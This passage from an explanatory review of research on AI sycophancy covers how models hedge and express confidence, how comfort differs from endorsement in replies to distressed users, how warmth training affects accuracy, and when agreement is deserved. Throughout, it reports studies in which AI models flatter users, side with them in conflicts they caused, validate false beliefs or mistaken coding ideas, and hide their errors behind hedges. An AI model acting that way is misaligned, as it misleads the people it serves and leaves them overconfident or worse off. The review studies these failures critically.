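But 67% of Qwen's answers contained no hedge or expression of confidence, and 41% of those were wrong. By these figures, about 72% of the answers that Qwen marked "not sure" were wrong, close to the 70% in the cost example. However, the hedges in that example appeared on 70% of the wrong answers, while Qwen's "not sure" appeared on only about 7%. A user who checked only the "not sure" answers would miss nearly all of Qwen's mistakes.

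The choice of hedge can also be unreliable. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They required only that a model use a hedge such as "perhaps" consistently for the same level of its own confidence, even if people use the word differently. To estimate that confidence, they had the model answer the same question several more times and counted how often the new answers did not contradict the original.

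Within one set of questions, each phrase corresponded to a fairly steady level of confidence. For GPT-5, the average error in predicting confidence from the phrase was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers applied the same meanings to another set of questions, the error rose to 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases covered a narrow range of confidence and their order changed considerably between sets.

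Most of the 13 models kept their phrases in roughly the same order across the sets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between the orders fell from 0.88 to 0.27 once Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge. A user of such a model may learn something from seeing a hedge, but can't infer much from whether it is "probably" or "possibly". The method also measures consistency, not truth, so a model that consistently makes the same mistake will appear confident.

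Models do better when they only have to put a known probability into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models lists of 100 simulated estimates of a risk, such as a flood or an allergic reaction. For each list, the models chose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the certainty of the estimate. The researchers scored how well the phrases followed the order of the underlying numbers, with a penalty for unused phrases. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood but 0.37 for uncertainty, or 0.57 when the researchers measured uncertainty by the variance of the estimates. The other models generally did worse on both.

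The low score for uncertainty is partly due to a demanding test. For likelihoods near 50%, the standard deviation ranged from about 1.6 percentage points for the most certain estimates in the study to about 7 for the least certain. A sensible adviser might call all of these estimates fairly certain, but a model scored higher if it spread them across the whole scale, up to "completely uncertain". The result therefore supports using GPT-5.4 to express a probability in words, but doesn't show how well it can explain that a probability is based on weak evidence.

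The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) instructed models to answer exam questions with an expression of certainty or doubt. When GPT-4o expressed strong certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English, about 15% in Japanese and 18% in Mandarin. In Japanese, 59% of the expressions it used were weak ones such as "I think", far more than in English.

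Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual participants the openings of answers to difficult geography questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. The same people relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. Hedges are common in Japanese, so readers may treat them as politeness rather than a warning. This fits the concern that users stop heeding hedges that appear everywhere, although the experiment compared languages and did not test whether people grow used to hedges over time.

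Rathi and colleagues also multiplied the error rate of strongly worded answers by people's reliance on them. For GPT-4o, the resulting risk was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The error and reliance rates come from different questions, so their product is only a rough estimate of the risk in actual use. GPT-4o is also now an old model. The most recent models in any of these tests are from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may be better at expressing uncertainty where it is warranted.

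### Rewriting a vague answer

Even a well-placed hedge leaves the user to work out what is doubtful and how to resolve it. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that picks out doubtful passages in a long answer, explains the problem with each and suggests what to do about it. In a test with 18 people, users checked answers more efficiently and with less effort than when they saw only confidence cues. The tool combined several changes, so the test can't show which of them helped. An assistant can still include the same information in an ordinary sentence.

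Suppose a man asks whether he can upgrade his laptop, an imaginary model called the Corvo 14, to 32 GB of memory. An assistant replies, "Many laptops support memory upgrades, but compatibility can vary depending on several factors. It may be best to consult the manufacturer or a qualified technician before making a purchase." This is true of almost any laptop, so the assistant could give the same reply whether every Corvo 14 could take 32 GB or none could. The man still doesn't know whether there is a particular reason to doubt the upgrade would work, or what to ask the manufacturer.

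A better answer would be, "I can't tell whether yours will take it, because the Corvo 14 came in two versions. One has a slot for 32 GB, and the other has its memory fixed to the board. The model number is on the label underneath. If it ends in S, you have the slot, and if it ends in F, you can't add the memory." This is about twice as long, but the man now knows what is uncertain and why, and he can find out which version he has by checking the label.

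## When a supportive tone helps someone in distress

People who write to assistants when they are upset may want more than information. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly a quarter of US adults, and more than one in eight adolescents and young adults, used language models for mental health support. A kind tone may help these users, but it is easy to confuse with agreement. In the controlled rewrite pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, the agreeable versions also validated the user's perspective, so someone who preferred such a version may have liked the comfort or may have liked hearing that the user was right.

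### Four replies to one message

Suppose a woman writes, "My sister ruined my wedding on purpose. She announced her pregnancy in the middle of her toast, and I can't stop crying." An assistant could offer her four kinds of support.

| Kind of support | Reply | What the reply assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | "You expected a toast about your marriage, so of course that hurt." | Her feelings make sense, given what she experienced |
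| Reassurance | "It feels awful now, but it will probably hurt less in a few weeks." | Things will get better |
| Reframing | "Could she have been too excited to think about how you would feel?" | There may be another explanation |
| Endorsement | "She knew exactly what she was doing. She couldn't bear you getting the attention." | The sister meant to do harm |

Emotional validation is appropriate whether or not the sister meant any harm. Endorsement requires knowing her motives, and the assistant has heard only one side. Reassurance is a prediction, so it may turn out to be false. Reframing, such as suggesting that the sister was just excited, can also go wrong. If the woman adds that her sister had told a cousin she would "steal the show", that suggestion would be dismissive, and it would be reasonable to agree that the sister planned it.

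A single sentence can validate someone's feelings and also endorse their account of events. For example, "Of course that hurt, and she knew it would" validates the hurt and then endorses a claim about what the other person knew, and someone in tears may not notice the change.

Validation can also be done badly. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, score validation by three rules: a reply should acknowledge what the user shared, represent it accurately and leave personal decisions to the user. An assistant would break the first rule if it helped the woman write to her sister without mentioning her distress, the second if it called her "traumatised", and the third if it insisted that she cut off contact.

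### What research on human conversation found

Dismissing someone's feelings can make stress worse. In an experiment published in 2011, Chad Shenk and Alan Fruzzetti had 60 students do stressful mental arithmetic and report how they felt. The experimenter treated some students' feelings as understandable and dismissed others'. Students whose feelings were dismissed had more negative moods, faster heart rates and higher skin conductance, a sign of arousal. The difference could reflect the harm of dismissal as much as the benefit of validation.

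Communication researchers call a message person-centred if it acknowledges someone's feelings and helps them put those feelings into words. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 23 studies, Andrew High and James Dillard found that such messages generally had better outcomes than less person-centred ones. But many studies in this field ask people to rate written messages about imagined troubles, so much of the evidence is about which messages people approve of.

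Comfort and reframing seem to have different effects. In an experiment published by Frédéric Nils and Bernard Rimé in 2012, people watched a distressing film and then talked about it with a listener. Some listeners offered comfort, and others encouraged the person to see the film differently. Comfort had social benefits, such as making people feel less alone, but only reframing reduced the film's later emotional impact. A film may be easier to rethink than a wedding, because viewers have no stake in who was to blame.

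Support can also keep someone focused on a grievance. Psychologists call it co-rumination when two people repeatedly discuss the same problem, speculate about its causes and dwell on how bad it feels. Amanda Rose introduced the concept in a 2002 study of 608 schoolchildren. Those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships, but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. In 2007, Rose, Wendy Carlson and Erika Waller reported on 813 schoolchildren they had followed for six months. Co-rumination predicted better friendships among both girls and boys, but worsening symptoms only among girls. The studies are correlational, so something else might explain part of the link.

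Co-rumination shows that people can approve of conversations that leave them worse off. If the woman and a friend discuss the toast every evening, each conversation may leave her feeling understood while she becomes increasingly certain that her sister hates her. A friend will eventually want to talk about something else, but an assistant will discuss the toast at any hour, as often as she wants. It is unclear whether such conversations with an assistant have the same effect as co-rumination between friends.

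### Comfort and agreement in an assistant's replies

Chi and colleagues tested whether an assistant that comforts people also endorses what they say. They collected 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from people venting and half from people seeking advice. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered each post three times, once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

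Two other language models then rated 8,930 of the replies on nine behaviours, and a statistical analysis sorted the behaviours into three groups. Soothe covers acknowledging feelings, calming the person and affirming their worth. Reframe covers offering another interpretation, explaining why a reaction is normal and gently questioning the person's moral judgement. Endorse covers agreeing with the person's view of what caused the problem, agreeing with their judgement of other people and intensifying the emotion.

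Endorse was almost uncorrelated with Soothe (0.04) and Reframe (−0.10), so more comforting replies were hardly more likely to take the user's side. Soothe and Reframe were more closely correlated (0.31). Each soothing behaviour appeared in at least 80% of replies, while each endorsing behaviour appeared in 19% to 40%.

The friend and therapist instructions both made replies more soothing, but they had opposite effects on endorsement. The table shows each change in standard deviations, compared with replies without special instructions.

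| Instruction | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Licensed therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

These changes are modest, but they show a model can become more comforting while agreeing less. Length doesn't explain the result. After Chi and colleagues adjusted for length, the friend and therapist replies no longer differed reliably in how soothing they were, and the gap in endorsement grew from about 0.31 to 0.43.

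The friend replies intensified the user's emotion about as often as the therapist replies did, but they agreed more often with the user's explanation of events (by 13 percentage points) and moral judgement of other people (by 7 points). In the wedding case, the extra agreement might be a calm "It does sound like she planned this", which is harder to spot than an outburst against the sister.

Replies to people who were venting contained 0.31 standard deviations more endorsement than replies to people asking for advice. The gap between the friend and therapist replies was also larger for venting. People who vent may be the most likely to want someone on their side, and they rarely ask in their posts whether another explanation is possible.

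To find out whether lay readers notice endorsement, the researchers showed 90 of the replies to 94 adults in the United States without saying which instruction had produced each one. Two annotators with clinical training independently rated 60 of these replies and agreed on 30 instances of endorsing behaviour. A majority of the lay readers detected 18 of the 30, or 60%, though with so few instances the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Lay readers detected 86% of soothing behaviours.

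They also rated the three kinds of reply as similarly helpful, at 2.87 out of 4 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for no instruction. Training a reward model on such ratings would do little to make it score the therapist's replies above the friend's.

Endorsement is hard to identify even for trained people. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the two annotators' agreement was 0.80 for soothing but 0.40 for endorsement. The 30 instances were the ones they agreed on, so they were probably clearer than most. Lay raters may miss even more of the subtle ones. The lay raters were also reading about strangers' problems.

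The study examined only the first reply to each post and did not measure what happened afterwards. Chi and colleagues suggest that endorsement could escalate a conflict, but note that it may be right when others really have treated the user unfairly.

### How much agreement people trust

People notice blatant agreement. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) wrote descriptions of conflicts and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to help write replies at five levels of validation. The lowest level questioned the user's view, and the next took no side. The third offered limited, polite support. The fourth praised the user and took their side, and the fifth glorified their view. They kept 501 valid questionnaires about personal conflicts and 502 about work conflicts.

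Participants noticed the replies becoming more sycophantic, with the sharpest increase between the middle level and the fourth. They trusted the assistant most and thought it most competent when its replies were neutral or moderately supportive, and both ratings fell when it began to flatter. The fall was clearest in work conflicts. Participants also generally found the assistant warmest at moderate support and less warm as the praise increased.

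The exception was personal conflicts about a relationship, such as the quarrel over the wedding, where perceived warmth rose again at the most flattering level. Trust also seemed to fall somewhat less in some of these conflicts. Yu and Rau suggest that people may take strong agreement as emotional support when the conflict is personal, even if they also recognise it as sycophantic.

Yu and Rau's top two levels contained open flattery, while the friend replies in Chi and colleagues' study mostly agreed in a measured tone. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict with those of Chi and colleagues, whose lay raters often missed endorsement and did not mark it down. A user who would laugh at "You are a saint for putting up with her" may still accept "It does sound like she planned this".

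Even users who notice flattery may find it hard to resist. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) reports interviews and focus groups in which participants called an AI's flattery "glazing", and those who recognised it still felt drawn to it. The paper adds that a model can reinforce a person's interpretation without explicitly agreeing, for instance by leaving out evidence against it.

Clinicians also pay attention to when a reply moves on from comfort. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (Lee, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 22 mental health experts, including trainees, read scripted conversations in which the relationship between a user and a chatbot had become strained. They described how they would respond, then rated responses by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

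The models matched the researchers' labels for the type of strain more often than the experts did, but the experts rated the models' responses only moderately effective. They said the models tended to move to problem-solving too soon. Gemini, for example, chose to change the task or goal in 11 of 21 conversations, while the experts often validated the user's reaction or invited them to say more. The experts' ratings of a script are better informed than a lay reader's approval, but they don't show how the user would have fared.

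### Whether support from an AI changes what happens later

An AI's reply can make people feel heard, at least briefly. In a 2024 study by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, people felt more heard after reading AI-written replies to their own situations than after reading human-written ones, but they felt less heard when told that a reply came from an AI. In 2025, Matan Rubin and colleagues reported nine studies, with more than 6,000 participants, in which people judged the same AI-written replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. Part of the value of being heard may therefore come from knowing that another person chose to listen, which better wording can't provide.

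Feeling heard may reduce loneliness. Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported in 2025 that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos, and that feeling heard helped explain the effect. Participants who used a companion daily for a week also felt less lonely after their conversations. This repeated short-term relief helps a lonely person, but a week is too short to show whether companion users start seeing their friends less.

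Longer trials have produced mixed results. In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues published a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, while the rest were on a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell more in the Therabot group, by 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations at four and eight weeks, which is usually considered a large effect.

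This is good evidence that an AI system can help some people in distress, but only weak evidence about the effect of tone. Therabot's developers built it around methods from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to examine and change unhelpful thoughts, and staff supervised its use. A general assistant that only comforts and agrees might have no such effect. People on a waiting list also know they aren't receiving treatment, which can widen the difference between the groups.

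A four-week trial, also from 2025, is closer to everyday use. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice, for personal conversations, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Compared with those who could talk about anything, people assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable.

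The link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't show that the chatbot caused harm, because participants chose how much to use it and lonelier people may have wanted to talk more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one. It does show that users can't assume personal conversations with a chatbot will make them less lonely.

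Agreement may affect users separately from kindness. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an AI that affirmed users' views with a neutral one that presented several perspectives. The researchers gave both the same instructions on tone and conversational style, so they could attribute differences to affirmation. The effect in the title developed over time, which suggests that users wouldn't notice it when rating a reply. Someone used to an AI that always agrees may find it more effort to talk to people, who sometimes disagree.

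Some users describe similar harms, though others describe benefits. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions about ChatGPT, in which some people said that constant validation could encourage users to cut off relationships. About 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and some users compared it with established methods in psychotherapy. People who choose to post aren't a representative sample, so these reports show what can happen but not how often.

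### Whether warmth makes a model less accurate

A supportive assistant still has to answer questions correctly. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026) tested whether making a model warmer affects its accuracy. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models on the warmer replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

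The warm models made more errors than the originals on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions, with average increases of 4.9 to 8.6 percentage points depending on the task. The abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The table shows how the gap between warm and original models changed when the researchers added a personal statement to the question.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models |
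|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In the paper's example, a user who feels down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The warm model comforts him and agrees, while the original model politely corrects him. A sad user may therefore be more likely to receive a wrong answer from a model trained to be supportive.

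A response can comfort someone without agreeing with their false belief. For example, "I'm sorry you're having such a hard time. The Earth is round, though" is both kind and correct. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from human writing that warm people tend to avoid contradicting others, so training on a warm style also brought out a tendency to agree.

To check whether the warmth caused the losses, rather than the additional training, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models performed about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept their general abilities in most tests, and their shorter replies explained little of the difference. Instructing models to be warm, without further training, produced smaller and less consistent losses.

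Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the experiment lacked the most direct comparison, training on the original replies with no change of tone. A cold style might improve accuracy and so hide damage from the training. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source, using the original replies, warm rewrites or rewrites whose tone depended on the subject.

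Training on the original, neutral replies lowered accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones. Averaged across the three models, accuracy on trivia was 49.3% after neutral training and 49.7% after warm training. On medical exam questions, it was 59.3% and 59.0%. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the loss came from training the models on conversations unlike the test questions.

The study weakens the claim that warmth was the cause, but it doesn't refute the original experiment. It used small models and almost ten times as many conversations as the original, and training on that many could have damaged the models generally enough to hide an effect of tone. It also tested misconceptions and medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which give a model little opportunity to soften a correction, while Ibrahim and colleagues scored open-ended replies. Their cold-trained models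 also kept their accuracy, so training on these conversations doesn't always cause losses of this size.

One of the newer results supports the original concern. Shi and colleagues built a second training set from material closer to the tests, in two versions, one warm throughout and one whose tone varied by subject. On a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the warm version lowered honesty in all three models, from 50% to 27% in Llama, 31% to 22% in Qwen and 68% to 55% in DeepSeek. The varied version scored higher than the warm one in all three. The test had only 125 questions, so the smallest of these differences could be due to chance, but the pattern suggests that a model should not use the same warmth for everything.

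Their tests of instructions gave similar results. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply lowered its trivia score from 73.2% to 62.0%, while telling it to be warm about emotions and direct about facts gave its best score. In another test, Llama's accuracy on medical questions fell from 43% to 29% when the user also expressed an emotion, although nobody had trained it to be warm. It sometimes directed these users to crisis services without answering their questions. A referral can be vital for someone in danger, but it doesn't help a frustrated user who only wants information about a medicine.

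Together, the two studies suggest that warmth can reduce accuracy when developers apply it to every answer, but not that it has to. Separating warmth from sycophancy inside a model may still be difficult. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) adjusted a model's internal activations to increase warmth and reduce sycophancy at the same time. Reducing sycophancy also reduced warmth, even after the study removed the part that the two adjustments shared.

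Pulipaka and colleagues found a similar conflict in eight current models, and a way to avoid much of it. A simulated user pressured each model over five messages, and another language model judged the replies for sycophancy and how well they responded to the user's feelings. With ordinary instructions, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test this. Almost all of these failures came after the first reply, so studies of single replies may miss many of them.

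Instructions to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model but made the replies colder. In Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while failures to respond properly to the user's feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. In GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, while failures to respond properly to feelings rose from 0.9% to 15.5%.

The researchers then wrote instructions telling models to be firm about facts and proportionately warm, and tried them on four of the models. Gemini's sycophancy fell to 24.9% and Astra's to 8.2%, and each of the four mishandled the user's feelings in at most 2 of 110 conversations. Sycophancy was still 5 to 18 points higher than with the accuracy instructions, so some of the conflict remained. Pulipaka and colleagues also adjusted the new instructions by hand to do well on their own scoring rules, and the simulated users had no feelings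 to soothe. The result therefore shows only that a model can sound kind without giving in so often.

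## When agreement and praise are deserved

An assistant that avoids flattery still has to agree with users who are right. Suppose a man owes money on a credit card that charges 22% interest and has a savings account that pays 4%. He asks whether he should pay off the card before adding to his savings, and the assistant correctly says yes. But the same assistant might also have said yes if he had asked whether to build up his savings first. In that case, its agreement was not evidence that his plan was good, even though the plan was good.

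Agreement is deserved if the user is right and the assistant would have disagreed had the user been wrong. The same sentence can therefore be deserved from one assistant and sycophantic from another, and one reply isn't enough to tell which it is. When a question has no wrong answer, such as what colour to paint a kitchen, agreeing does little harm unless the user mistakes the agreement for an independent opinion.

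### How much agreement should change a user's mind

Bayes' rule gives the confidence a user should have after the assistant agrees. Let p be the user's confidence beforehand, a the share of right claims that the assistant agrees with, and b the share of wrong claims that it agrees with. Then

confidence after agreement = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

The table applies this to a user who is 60% sure of a claim and consults one of two assistants.

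| | Selective assistant | Agreeable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with right claims | 90% | 95% |
| Agrees with wrong claims | 20% | 90% |
| User's confidence should become, after agreement | 87% | 61% |
| User's confidence should become, after disagreement | 16% | 43% |

The agreeable assistant agrees with correct claims slightly more often than the selective one does, but its agreement is almost worthless because it also agrees with nearly all the wrong ones. A user who knew this would ignore the agreement and lose only the time spent asking. Users are harmed when they treat the agreeable assistant as if it were selective. They then feel 87% sure of claims that are right 61% of the time, so they expect 13 errors in 100 claims but make 39.

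An assistant can also mislead a user without stating anything false, by choosing examples that fit what the user already believes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models sycophancy as this kind of sampling problem. Each example seems to confirm the belief, so the user grows more confident without getting closer to the truth.

### Whether models separate the two kinds of agreement

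Developers could reduce sycophancy more safely if deserved and undeserved agreement worked differently inside a model. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for such a difference using sums and simple facts that the models got right when nobody suggested an answer. In each test, the user claimed an answer, and the researchers called the model's agreement genuine if the claim was right and sycophantic if it was wrong. They also added exaggerated praise, such as "You are fantastic", to some replies.

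A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, the researchers compared the average activations with and without each behaviour to find a direction for that behaviour. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost the same, with a similarity of about 0.99 on a scale where 1 is identical and 0 is unrelated. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat in later layers. The direction for praise had little in common with either kind of agreement in any layer.

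The researchers then added these directions to the model's activations while it wrote. Adding the one for sycophantic agreement changed how often the model agreed with wrong claims by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers. The largest change in either of the other behaviours averaged 1.0 point. The effect was less selective on harder questions about common misconceptions, where the intended change was 4.5 times the largest side effect.

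These results help explain why Fein and colleagues could not remove only the undeserved agreement from reward models. A direction that captures agreement in general will affect both deserved and undeserved agreement, whereas a more specific one might affect only the undeserved kind. But nobody has shown that using a more specific direction would work in reward models.

The study's definition of genuine agreement is also weaker than that of deserved agreement, since an assistant that always agrees is "genuine" whenever the user happens to be right. Because the two kinds of agreement differ only in whether the claim is true, their directions may partly reflect the model's information about its truth. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not try to separate deserved praise from undeserved praise, but they did show that a developer can't assume a model that has stopped agreeing with errors has also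 stopped flattering people.

### Agreement about personal conflicts

Disputes between people have no answer key, so an assistant can take the user's side without contradicting any known fact. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models do this. One of their datasets contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. In one example given by The Decoder, a technology news site, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

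According to Cheng and colleagues, AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That figure seems to be an average, in percentage points, of results from three datasets. On general requests for advice, human advisers affirmed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. When given descriptions of potentially harmful actions, models affirmed the action 47% of the time. These last two results exclude replies that took no explicit position, which were the majority. For a typical model, the advice result includes replies to 885 of the 3,027 requests.

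Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or told them they were wrong, as the community had. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with an AI for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of the affirming version, compared with the disapproving one, on seven-point scales.

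| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated author varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Willingness to repair covered apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 50% of those who had received affirmation apologised or admitted fault in their message, compared with 75% of the others. People who received affirmation also trusted the AI more. They often described it as objective or fair, and those who thought their adviser was more objective were more strongly affected.

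A warm tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. The effect came from taking the user's side, which supports the distinction between emotional validation and endorsement. The affirming replies also mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which may partly explain the effect.

These experiments are the strongest evidence that people can prefer an answer that serves them worse, but their design makes the size of the harm uncertain. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, which has the same title and reports two of the three experiments, describes how the two AIs in the live chat were told to respond. One had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference between the groups therefore combines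 the effects of affirmation and condemnation. The researchers had no neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

It is also unclear how many participants in the live chat should have apologised, because the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts and some people may have been in the right. The researchers measured intentions immediately after the conversation, and did not find out who later apologised or whether it helped. Neither AI could help participants judge their own conduct, since each would have reached the same verdict whatever the participant had done. Participants nevertheless rated the affirming AI more highly.

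### Agreement in decisions and problem-solving

Unlike the conflict experiments, Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) included a group that made its decisions without AI. The 1,500 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks from economics and related fields, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing or forecasting the stock market. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after chatting with an ordinary AI model, or after chatting with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

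The ordinary model was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the participant's leaning, and it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Yet talking to it moved people away from their initial leanings, and brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. In a survey, 82.3% of 249 researchers had predicted the opposite. In tasks with a correct answer, the chat improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

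A reply can open with agreement and still contain a fact or an objection that the user missed. Conlon and Schwardmann think this explains their result. Instructing the model to be more sycophantic raised the gap from 29 points to 59 and weakened the moderating effect, so sycophancy did influence people. But even the more sycophantic model did not push choices significantly further apart than no chat.

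People also found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable. They were comparing it with ordinary agreement, whereas the participants who preferred affirmation in the personal conflicts were comparing affirmation with condemnation, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Yu and Rau found that trust was highest for neutral or moderately supportive replies, which also suggests that people like some agreement but not an unlimited amount.

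The findings are reassuring only about certain kinds of decision. Participants had little personal history with the problems and had just read a full description of each. Someone who has spent a month angry with a colleague may respond differently. In the subjective tasks, moving away from an initial preference also isn't necessarily an improvement, because that preference may have been right for the person.

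Sycophancy did much more damage in a small experiment with novices. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) planted four errors in each of two machine-learning programs, which make predictions from patterns in data, and asked 24 undergraduates to repair them. Participants wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix the program with a chatbot's help. For one program, they used a chatbot that validated mistaken ideas, and for the other, a chatbot that tended to correct them.

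With the corrective chatbot, participants achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement in the program's predictions, compared with 4.8% with the sycophantic one. They brought a similar number of misconceptions to each. But unhelpful over-reliance, such as adding conceptually wrong code after the chatbot had confirmed a mistaken idea, accounted for 47.4% of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% of those with the corrective one. One student spent several turns trying to fix irrelevant code that the sycophantic chatbot had supplied to support his mistaken idea. He said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

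The students gave the two chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. In interviews, 17 of the 24 mentioned no difference related to sycophancy, and some blamed their own questions for the poorer results. But the students rated the corrective chatbot higher for offering alternative ideas and thought their program had improved more with it. Their ratings therefore contained some useful information that a single question about helpfulness would not have captured.

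The two chatbots differed more than those users would normally encounter. The researchers gave a separate model the solutions so that it could identify each student's misconceptions, then passed these to both chatbots. An ordinary assistant would detect students' mistakes less reliably. Still, the experiment suggests why agreement can harm novices. The students had to begin with their own theories and had little time, so working on a wrong theory used up time they needed. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, by contrast, participants could ignore the agreeable opening and use the rest of the model's response.

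### What models assume people want

AI models may sometimes give undeserved agreement because they misjudge why a user is asking a question. Someone who asks "Did I do something wrong?" may want comfort or a judgement. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe what the writers of such messages probably wanted. On collections of personal dilemmas, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions.

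The researchers then asked people what kind of response they would expect to the same questions. When the questions hinted at a wish for validation, people expected reassurance or emotional support in 94% of answers if the question was put to another person, but in only 58% if it was put to an AI. For posts from the Reddit forum, the figures were 68% and 54%. The researchers suggest that models learn from conversations between people and don't adjust for what users want from a machine.

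People still expected support from the AI in more than half the answers, so the models' assumption is often right. Some of the gap may also come from the two groups answering slightly different questions. One group imagined asking an AI and said what support they would expect, while the other judged what somebody else was seeking.

Adjusting the activations linked to these assumptions made two Llama models less sycophantic by the researchers' measure. However, the measure counts emotional validation as sycophancy, so part of the improvement may be that the models comforted users less. The change was small for accepting a user's flawed account without challenging it, the form of sycophancy closest to endorsement.

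### Praise for someone's work

Unlike agreement, praise is a judgment of the quality of a piece of work, and it can affect how hard the person tries next. It is deserved if the assistant would have praised weaker work less. Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this by asking assistants to comment on poems, arguments and solutions to mathematics problems. Comments on the same text were more positive when the user claimed to like it and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. Praise that shifts with the user's stated opinion repeats what writers already think of their work.

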